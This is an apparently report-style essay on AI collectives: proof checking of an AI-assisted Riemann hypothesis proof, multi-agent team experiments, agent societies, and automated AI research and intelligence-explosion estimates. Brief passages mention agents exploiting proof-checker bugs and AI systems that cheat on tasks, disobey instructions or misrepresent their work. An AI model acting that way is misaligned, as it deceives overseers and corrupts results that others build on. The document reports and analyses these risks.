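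Using several checkers guards against a bug in one of them, since another programmer is unlikely to have made the same mistake. Forecasters give the same reason for combining judges whose errors differ. The precaution became more urgent in 2026, when AI models began to find such bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, although in *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner reported not having seen one do so unless asked. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound, and the Riemann proof passed that checker too.

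Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The theorems relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude's help, but the results depend on the kernels rather than on Claude's judgment. The scripts are public, so others can repeat the checks.

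On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Such a drastic rewrite would normally be risky, but a checker let Sernau's team delete or replace anything and find out whether the proof still held.

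People could rely on the theorem before any of them had followed the whole argument. A few days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft has 265 pages and still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

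### How much of a collective was it?

One could count Alpöge, Claude, the checkers, Mathlib's 700 contributors, and OpenAI's researchers and models as members of this collective. It did something that no organisation of people had managed in 167 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) lists other AI results from the same six months, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

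But 167 years of failure don't show that the best possible organisation would have failed. Few mathematicians worked directly on the hypothesis at any one time, because doing so was unlikely to help their careers. Nobody ever organised anything like the ten-year team of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard. One person working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may even have come close. He has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he had shared with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz notes that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it, the Riemann hypothesis will no longer be an example of a problem that people can't solve without AI.

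Even if a large group of people could have found the proof eventually, it is hard to believe that they could have found it and written it out in full formal detail within six weeks. Mixed teams now seem to surpass human organisations in at least some kinds of mathematical research. This is still a single field, so it does not amount to superintelligence.

A more modest description is that one very strong model found the proof, with a person to guide it and a program to check it. The best way to choose between the descriptions is to ask what would have happened without each member. Without Claude, Alpöge would have lacked much of the technical argument. Without Lean, he and Claude might have found the same proof, but they could not have been sure of it, and nobody else would have believed them. The hundreds of people who built Mathlib were also needed, but they had supplied the foundations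 beforehand and took no part in the search.

Alpöge's own importance is the most disputed. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. (Marcus also gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).) According to Quanta Magazine, too, this result seems to have needed its human guide, unlike other recent ones by AI. Claude's failure earlier in the year is only weak evidence of this, because OpenAI had not yet published the result that Alpöge started from, and the model may have been weaker.

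OpenAI's results are evidence on the other side. In October the company announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but has most of the same consequences. It named no individual as the proof's author. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the proof as a surprising synthesis of known ideas, some of which came from living number theorists. People had contributed to the proof through their published work, even if nobody guided the model day by day.

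To establish synergy, someone would have to give the same model the same problem and literature many times without Alpöge, and nobody has reported doing this. The test would now be hard to run fairly, because a model that has seen the proof cannot rediscover it. I have little confidence in any guess here, but the available accounts favour synergy between Alpöge and Claude. They do not suggest that a larger team would have done better. As in chess, a few strong members did the creative work, and many more people around them made it possible to trust the result.

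### Certain proofs and surprising dates

A proof checker makes one feature of a collective's behaviour very predictable, even if nobody understands the members. If the kernel is sound and the formal statement is the right one, every proof the collective accepts will be valid, whoever or whatever produced it. This makes the rare failure that matters most in mathematics, a false theorem that others build on, extremely unlikely.

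The checker doesn't help predict which problem will be solved next. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until about 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s, Mowshowitz reports. He adds that many forecasters there don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Williams cites superforecasters who gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

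People who knew the members well predicted the proof no better. In August Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques behind Claude's improved bound to lead to a proof. That may have been right, since the eventual proof came from other ideas, but readers could not tell from it how close a proof was. When a user asked Claude about the chance of a proof in a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent.

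The Equational Theories Project was easier to forecast than work on the Riemann hypothesis. It had 22 million similar questions, so the share that a given method settled in the first week was a good indication of how far the method would go, though not of which questions would take longest to settle. The Riemann hypothesis is a single question, and a proof checker only accepts or rejects each attempt. After a thousand rejections, an outside observer can't tell whether the next attempt will succeed or the whole approach is hopeless.

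After the announcement, the chance on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought the earlier price had been too low.

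## Teams of AI agents: when adding members helps and when it hurts

Unlike a talented mathematician, a good AI agent can be copied, so a company can run a hundred of them at once. Some researchers expect teams of agents to do things that no single AI system could. But experiments have often found that agents interfere with one another so much that a single agent given the team's whole budget would have done better.

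### A patchwork of narrow systems

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of the optimistic view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without becoming a single mind with its own goals. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents with complementary skills that pass work to one another. People who tested each agent separately might not notice, because no single agent would be general.

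Genewein and colleagues define ASI using large groups of experts as the standard, and they list collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. The other three are enlarging AGI systems, finding a new approach to AI, and using AI to improve AI. All four could happen at once. They estimate that "effective compute", which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so someone who can run one agent today could run more agents than there are people.

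One reason many agents might be useful is that they can specialise. Suppose three specialists each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 40 per cent in the other two. On an even mixture of questions, each scores about 57 per cent. A program that always sends a question to the right specialist raises the score to 90 per cent, and one that picks the right specialist four times out of five raises it to 80 per cent. The gains might also compound. An agent that builds tools makes the others faster, and they may then discover something that helps it build better tools.

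But sending questions to the right specialist doesn't help with a question that is too hard for all three. A team like this can cover every field and still be no better at law than its legal specialist. To answer harder questions, the agents have to divide a problem between them or improve one another's answers.

### One budget, five kinds of organisation

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when adding agents helps. They gave nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks, instructions and tools, and varied how the agents were organised. They compared five kinds of organisation, or architectures, on six sets of tasks. Four sets used all nine models and two used eight, because Anthropic had withdrawn one, which made 260 configurations in total.

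The simplest architecture is a single agent, which works through a task step by step and can refer back to everything it has done. The other four are teams. Suppose three agents must find out whether a company can afford to buy a competitor. In an *independent* team, each investigates alone, and a program joins their reports together without comparing them or taking a vote. In a *centralised* team, another agent, the orchestrator, gives each a part of the question, checks what they send back, and combines it, perhaps over several rounds. A *decentralised* team has no orchestrator, and all the agents read one another's work and debate it until they reach a consensus. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its members can also send one another a limited number of messages.

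Every architecture had the same computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone. This is like comparing one employee who works for three days with three employees who work for one day each, with meetings counted as part of that day.

### Company accounts and a diorite wall

The results depended heavily on the task. These are the shares of tasks that each architecture completed, averaged over the language models:

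| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing problems in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working from a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The centralised team's relative gain in financial analysis was 80.8 per cent, and the independent team's relative loss in Minecraft was 70.0 per cent. Decentralised teams did best at web searches and office tasks, but beat the single agent by only about three percentage points. Across all teams and tasks, the average relative change was −0.3 per cent.

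Financial questions divide up easily. Kim and colleagues examined the records of one question about a merger and found that a single agent had gone through its sources one by one without covering enough of them. In a centralised team, one agent studied the news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The team did better than its best member would have done with the whole budget, which is synergy.

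To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in a grid, and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent's job was to research the recipe, which takes a single search, and another's was to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages among the three used up computing that it could have spent on the task.

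Financial analysis and Minecraft are about equally complex, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Kim and colleagues use. They differ in that each step in Minecraft depends on the one before, so a second agent has little to do in the meantime.

### Above 45 per cent

Adding agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. An agent that usually succeeds has less to gain from help, but communicating takes just as much effort. The figure comes from a statistical model in which the benefit of a larger team is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *P* is 0.17, a success rate of about 45 per cent.

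The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the true threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The results also include exceptions in both directions. Centralised teams did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, even though the single agent completed only 34 per cent of them, while decentralised teams did slightly better than the 63 per cent a single agent achieved on the office tasks.

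The threshold correctly predicted whether teamwork would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls it a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle.

Chance may explain part of the pattern. In those 16 combinations, each architecture attempted only 20 tasks. Suppose a single agent that would complete half of such tasks in the long run happens to complete 13 of these 20. An equally good team will probably complete about 10, so teamwork will seem harmful. If the single agent is unlucky and completes only 7, the same team will seem helpful. High single-agent scores would therefore tend to go with apparent losses from teamwork even if teamwork made no difference. Larger samples would reduce this problem.

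Even if the threshold is real, better models won't necessarily make teams useless. A new model may score above 45 per cent on tasks that used to need a team, but people will also give it harder tasks that it usually fails on its own.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could at most have roughly doubled, because single agents already failed at about half of the tasks.

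The order of the architectures still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads each report may notice a wrong figure and leave it out, whereas a program that only joins reports together will include it. Teams with some form of checking made about 23 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5 per cent more. Orchestrators were especially good at keeping track of facts the team had already established, which centralised teams overlooked 8 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for single agents. Hybrid teams, which have more complicated rules, misunderstood messages or confused their assignments 12 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for centralised teams.

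Centralised teams nevertheless completed about the same share of tasks overall as single agents. Unlike a proof checker, an orchestrator is a language model that can make mistakes, and it uses part of the team's budget to read the other agents' work.

### Ranking designs and predicting scores

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict how well each configuration would do from the strength of the language model, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents send. They repeatedly fitted their predictive model to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.373, which means its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than that from always guessing the average.

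The same model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 per cent of the configurations not used to fit it. A model based only on the language model's strength was right for 54 per cent, and choosing at random would be right for 20 per cent.

A model can rank architectures well while predicting their scores badly. Suppose it predicts that a single agent will complete 50 per cent of some tasks, a centralised team 40 per cent and an independent team 30 per cent. The tasks turn out harder than expected, and the real figures are 30, 22 and 15 per cent. All three predictions are far too high, but the ranking is right, because a mistake about the difficulty of the tasks affects every architecture in the same direction. The ranking is enough for an engineer choosing an architecture, but someone deciding whether to rely on the team at all needs the score.

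The 87 per cent applies to kinds of task that the model was fitted on. When the researchers left out one set of tasks and used the model to predict scores on it, the model did much less well. A useful comparison would be with the simpler rule of using whichever architecture worked best for other language models on the same tasks.

The measures of coordination contributed little. A model without them, using only the strength of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, had an *R*² of 0.360, almost as high as the full model's. Kim and colleagues also gave each architecture one fixed value for each measure, whatever the task. Because an architecture's amount of communication never varied separately from its other features, it is hard to tell from the data which of them matters most.

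### Four agents, nine agents, thirty-two

How far these results extend depends partly on the budget. A company with an urgent problem may be happy to pay for four agents that each work as long as a single agent would have, and the experiment didn't test that case. It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues give for every architecture an average of 4,800 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write). But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, which completed almost the same share of tasks. That couldn't happen if every architecture used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, their losses are even more striking and their gains in financial analysis less impressive.

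Most of the teams had no more than four agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of *n* agents takes 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns, in each of which an agent thinks and responds. A single agent took about 7 turns, and by this formula six agents would take 69 and ten would take 157. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. But in a separate test with up to nine agents, the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from expanding a centralised team beyond five.

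An experiment with larger teams suggests that organisation matters much more than size. In *SwarmSys* (2025), agents choose which parts of a problem to work on by following signals like the scent trails of ants, then debate their answers. Their accuracy on a set of exam questions rose three points, from 74.3 per cent with 4 agents to 77.3 with 14, then fell to 76.5 with 32. Agents without roles, matched to the work at random, stayed at about 43 or 44 per cent whatever their number, roughly 31 points below the organised team of four.

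Kim and colleagues mostly built each team from copies of one language model, which is the most important limitation for Drexler's and Tomašev's arguments. Such a team can divide up its work, but its members have the same strengths and probably make many of the same mistakes. The researchers also tried 13 mixed teams on the web searches. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. But most of the mixed teams paired strong general-purpose models with weaker ones, and none combined specialists that were each far better than the others at one job, like those in Drexler's collection of services.

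With Anthropic's models, as in the chess experiments, the manager did not have to be the strongest member of the team. A weak orchestrator directing strong agents scored 42 per cent, while a team of only strong members scored 32 per cent. Mixing did not help centralised teams of OpenAI's or Google's models in the same way, but in all three families strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

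The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much better ones. Better models might coordinate with fewer messages or need less help.

### Teaching agents to cooperate

Agents that work well alone do not necessarily work well together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half of their capability when two of them divided the work. The computer scientist Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that were instructed to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents could use part of their budget to study skills that other agents had developed. They built on those skills,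 but as a group they did no better than agents that used the same number of tokens to learn alone.

These agents had received little or no training in teamwork. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate and tested them on two tasks where adding members has very different effects.

In the first task, each agent receives a number, and at least one agent has to submit the whole team's numbers in order. Suppose each number has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a particular agent and being recorded correctly. In a team of four, that agent needs three numbers from the others and collects them all 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). In a team of sixteen, it needs fifteen and succeeds only 21 per cent of the time. To match the team of four, the larger team would need each message to be about 98 per cent reliable.

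In the second task, the agents look for the exit from a maze in which every junction has three doors leading further in. Any agent can find the exit alone, so extra members help even if they never communicate. If each agent has a 20 per cent chance and they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with sixteen.

Jha and colleagues argue that a team of agents is worth having only if it beats best-of-*N*, which means running several agents separately and keeping the best result. Best-of-*N* is harder to beat than the independent teams in Kim's experiment, where a program joined the agents' reports together without picking the best one. It requires a way to recognise a good result. This is easy in a maze, and a proof checker can do it in mathematics, which helps explain why very large teams are attractive to mathematicians. Jha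 and colleagues mention that developers used tens of thousands of agents to prove a theorem about the Navier–Stokes problem.

They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent decided when to send and read messages. If any member succeeded, all four received the same reward, reduced by up to a quarter for the tokens the team had used. This gave each agent a reason to help its teammates succeed and to avoid sending useless messages.

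The trained agents could work in larger teams than they had practised in. In teams of eight, they solved more than 25 times as many number problems as the strongest alternative. A ratio that large is possible only if the alternative solved fewer than 4 per cent of the problems, so it mostly reflects how hard the task is for untrained teams. The maze is a better test because agents working alone can do well at it. In the maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat best-of-*N* by up to 9.4 percentage points. The solo agents had trained with the same number of attempts and had the same token allowance.

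The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were artificial, but the experiment suggests that some of the losses in other studies come from agents' lack of practice at working together, which developers can address through training. But training could not have helped the team that made the diorite wall, because there was no work to divide.

### Two million agents and a counting game

Human groups sometimes organise themselves without anyone designing the team. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a large enough population of AI agents would do the same, using Moltbook, a social media platform with more than two million agents. The agents read posts, write their own, and reply to one another as they choose. The researchers added agents that looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers, then watched what the others did.

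There were three kinds of problem. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. In the second kind, a post asked for simple arithmetic and other agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to combine them to answer. In the third, the post gave a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and the next agent only had to continue the sequence.

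| Problem | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer in 4 of 35 discussions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 correct continuations in 17 replies |

Li and colleagues conclude that the society shows no collective intelligence, by which they mean synergy. Agents correctly answered 0.19 per cent of the posts containing exam questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models the agents run on, correctly answered 15.7 per cent alone. The gap mostly reflects how rarely agents replied. On the 35 questions that were discussed, Claude alone answered 7 correctly and the discussions contained 4 correct answers. These numbers are too small to show with any confidence which did better.

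The discussions were poor. About three quarters of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for an interesting problem. To see whether the comments contained useful hints, the researchers removed any that stated an answer and showed the rest to nine language models. Three models then did better, five did worse, and one did the same. Elsewhere on the platform, even popular posts led to hardly any conversations, though they attracted many separate replies.

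Nobody had given the agents a common goal or a reason to help, so the test is weak evidence of what two million agents could achieve if someone organised them. It does show that many capable agents who are free to talk will not necessarily start solving problems together.

It also shows that a forecast based only on the members can fail badly. At least nine in ten of the 103 arithmetic posts got no answer, though agents who attempted one were almost always right. Someone who knew that these agents could do simple arithmetic might have expected correct answers to nearly all the posts. To predict the lack of answers, they would have needed to know how often an agent replies to a stranger.

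### Building things in a shared world

SwarmWorld, a simulation by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler, gives agents more reason to pay attention to one another's work. Envisioning's technology glossary entry *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical agents that share a space containing materials. They can build devices and write programs to control them. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances that the agents never saw. A simulator with fixed rules determines which devices still work, so the agents cannot succeed just by persuading one another that a design is good.

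The agents coordinate through stigmergy, responding to traces others have left in their surroundings, much as termites add material where other termites have already built. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent told it about one. Agents could also read and run the program that controlled a device, so they could build on a working design instead of starting again. Coordinating this way avoids much of the overhead of sending messages.

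The baseline was again best-of-*N*, with agents working in isolation. The shared societies produced a wider range of technologies that coped better with disturbances, but isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Downes (2026), in the commentary *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' description of this as "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when success depended on building up and maintaining many technologies.

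Both results are plausible. Producing the strongest device takes only one agent with an exceptionally good idea, and many separate attempts give many chances of that. Agents that copy existing work may try fewer different ideas. To build a broad collection, agents must notice what is missing, repair what breaks, and avoid building the same thing twice, which is easier when they can see one another's work.

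The agents also took on different roles without being assigned them. Some explored, some built, some looked after existing devices, and some connected groups that would otherwise have had little contact. Because the agents started out identical, studying one beforehand could not have revealed which would become a builder. The mix of roles may be easier to forecast, since agents tended to change roles as the society's technology matured.

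## AI laboratories: how far research speeds up with more automated researchers

An AI laboratory is a hybrid collective of researchers, agents and chips. The researchers decide what to study, and the agents write code and run experiments. The agents and experiments share a limited supply of chips. Unlike a chess team or a group of forecasters, a laboratory makes better AI, so its work improves its own agents. A laboratory that could run a million agents might soon build a superintelligence, or become one, if progress rose in proportion to their number. But if progress levelled off after the first hundred, the rest would add little.

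### What the laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI had an "automated research intern" by September 2026, according to its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model.

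In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models.

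Such percentages depend on which tasks the company counts. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the success charts in the September report leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40 and the other 20 are uncertain, the chart will show 50 per cent, although the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 60. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they probably keep some that they expect agents to do badly.

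Use of agents has grown much faster than the amount of research. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). By October the median was $2,400 a day at list prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the increase was modest. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher and ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, so tokens per experiment rose almost eightyfold, as the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*.

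Most of the tokens may still have been useful. Agents also use them to fix code, monitor training and analyse results, and researchers may learn more from an experiment that an agent has prepared carefully than from a hasty one. But adding agents doesn't provide the chips that experiments need or the time that researchers need to decide what to do with the results. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

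Anthropic has reported similar changes. The share of its approved code that AI writes rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The share of research and development (R&D) that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

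These measures cover who does the work, and a laboratory could automate much of its work without discovering anything sooner. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, though newer systems are probably getting close. Outsiders can't easily check this because much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies.

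Some of the agents' work may also only keep research from slowing down. Naam notes that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to *maintaining* its pace, which would make sense if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

If chips limit the number of experiments, agents could still help by choosing better ones. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If better choices raised the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, a laboratory short of chips would gain about as much as from doubling the chips it uses for experiments. In an early test of the whole process, an automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning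 conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

Today's systems also have many weaknesses, according to Chan and colleagues. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and they cannot complete some tasks at all. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need hours or days. Systems that score well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive. An agent that misrepresents its work would be especially harmful in a laboratory where other agents had to build on its results.

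Choosing experiments well is also only part of a researcher's judgement. An agent can see whether its last experiment brought it closer to its goal. A research group also has to decide which goal is worth pursuing and which of its findings would interest anyone, and experiments don't measure whether those decisions were good.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Naam's summary, it would consist of millions of AI minds, each more capable than a Nobel laureate across many fields and working much faster than a person. It would combine all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, because its power would come from quality, speed and numbers.

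Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, examines how a large population of automated researchers could arise without any new chips. If AI could do every task in AI research, from framing a question to training the next model, a laboratory could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who would improve the algorithms again. If each round of this loop took less time than the one before, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

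Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how large the first generation of automated researchers might be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models in one set of tests used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power than today's. Using all the chips for research would leave none to serve customers, but even 1 per cent of them could run 200,000 researchers, far more than any laboratory employs.

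Whether progress then accelerates depends on a race between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research effort. The number λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

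Chan and colleagues take their values for λ and β from a study by Ho and Whitfill of three areas of AI research, where the averages were 1.40 and 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent credible interval for the ratio λ/β includes values below 1, for which there would be no explosion. The data also come from years when laboratories were adding chips as well as researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been due to the chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but also mention errors that might make the estimates too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial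 training.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspect because it means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if a second team made the first more productive and never repeated or delayed its work. That is hard to believe of a million copies of the same agent, given that in experiments even four agents often did worse than one on the same budget. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio would be the same and progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

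Chips and time are further obstacles. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, then on the limited evidence available, better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Researchers don't know whether experiments must grow this way, because small ones sometimes predict the behaviour of large models well. Training runs can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Forethought concludes that both obstacles would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training.

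### Amdahl's law

A training run takes time because many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how such steps limit the benefit of adding processors, and the same reasoning applies to adding researchers.

Suppose a project takes one agent one year. A share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and the agents can divide the rest perfectly. With *n* agents, the sequential part still takes *s* years and the remainder takes (1 − *s*)/*n* years, so the project goes faster by a factor of

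1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If 5 per cent of the work must be done in sequence, 100 agents finish about 17 times as fast as one. A million agents finish just under 20 times as fast, and 20 is the limit for any number of agents, because the sequential part still takes one twentieth of the time one agent needs for the whole job. If a laboratory spends a year developing each new model, and three months of that is a training run that nobody can shorten, more agents can make development at most 4 times as fast.

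This calculation overstates how fast large teams work, since it assumes that coordination takes no time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, combines Amdahl's law with Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks. Under Brooks's law, the communication in a team grows with the square of its size, because ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Extra members can slow a project even if coordination time grows only in proportion to the team's size. Suppose that each agent adds 0.01 per cent of a year to the project in the earlier example. A hundred agents then finish about 14 times as fast as one agent, but a thousand finish less than 7 times as fast.

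The same formula applies when AI speeds up only some kinds of work. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) gives the example of making 40 per cent of a scientific project 90 times as fast, which makes the whole project only about 1.65 times as fast. If OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks were a fair sample of all its research, and agents did 46 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. Adding more agents to the same tasks would not raise that limit, but halving the time people need for the rest would double it.

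In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson responded to Amdahl's law by pointing out that extra workers can be used to attempt a larger project instead of finishing the same one sooner. If a team of 100 agents spends 5 per cent of its time on sequential work and the rest on parallel work, it does about 95 times as much as one agent would in the same period. A laboratory can use its extra agents to test 95 times as many ideas during a training run of the same length, though how much that helps depends on how good the extra ideas are.

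The share of the work that must be done in sequence can also change. Faster chips shorten a training run, and a better method may need fewer steps. But some problems seem to be sequential by nature. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, such as Conway's Game of Life. In that game, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and as far as anyone knows, a computer has to work through them in order. A thousand computers could each update part of the grid, but none could start on step 500 before the others had finished step 499. Parts of AI research may be like this, if the only way to find out what a model will do after training is to train it.

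### Slow corporations

A thought experiment from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports the optimists. A "slow corporation" with as much computing power as a present-day laboratory, but far fewer researchers who also think much more slowly, would surely make much less progress. By symmetry, a laboratory with far more and far faster researchers than today's should make much more progress, unless today's laboratories happen to be at the exact point where extra researchers stop helping. Chan and colleagues use a simpler version, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

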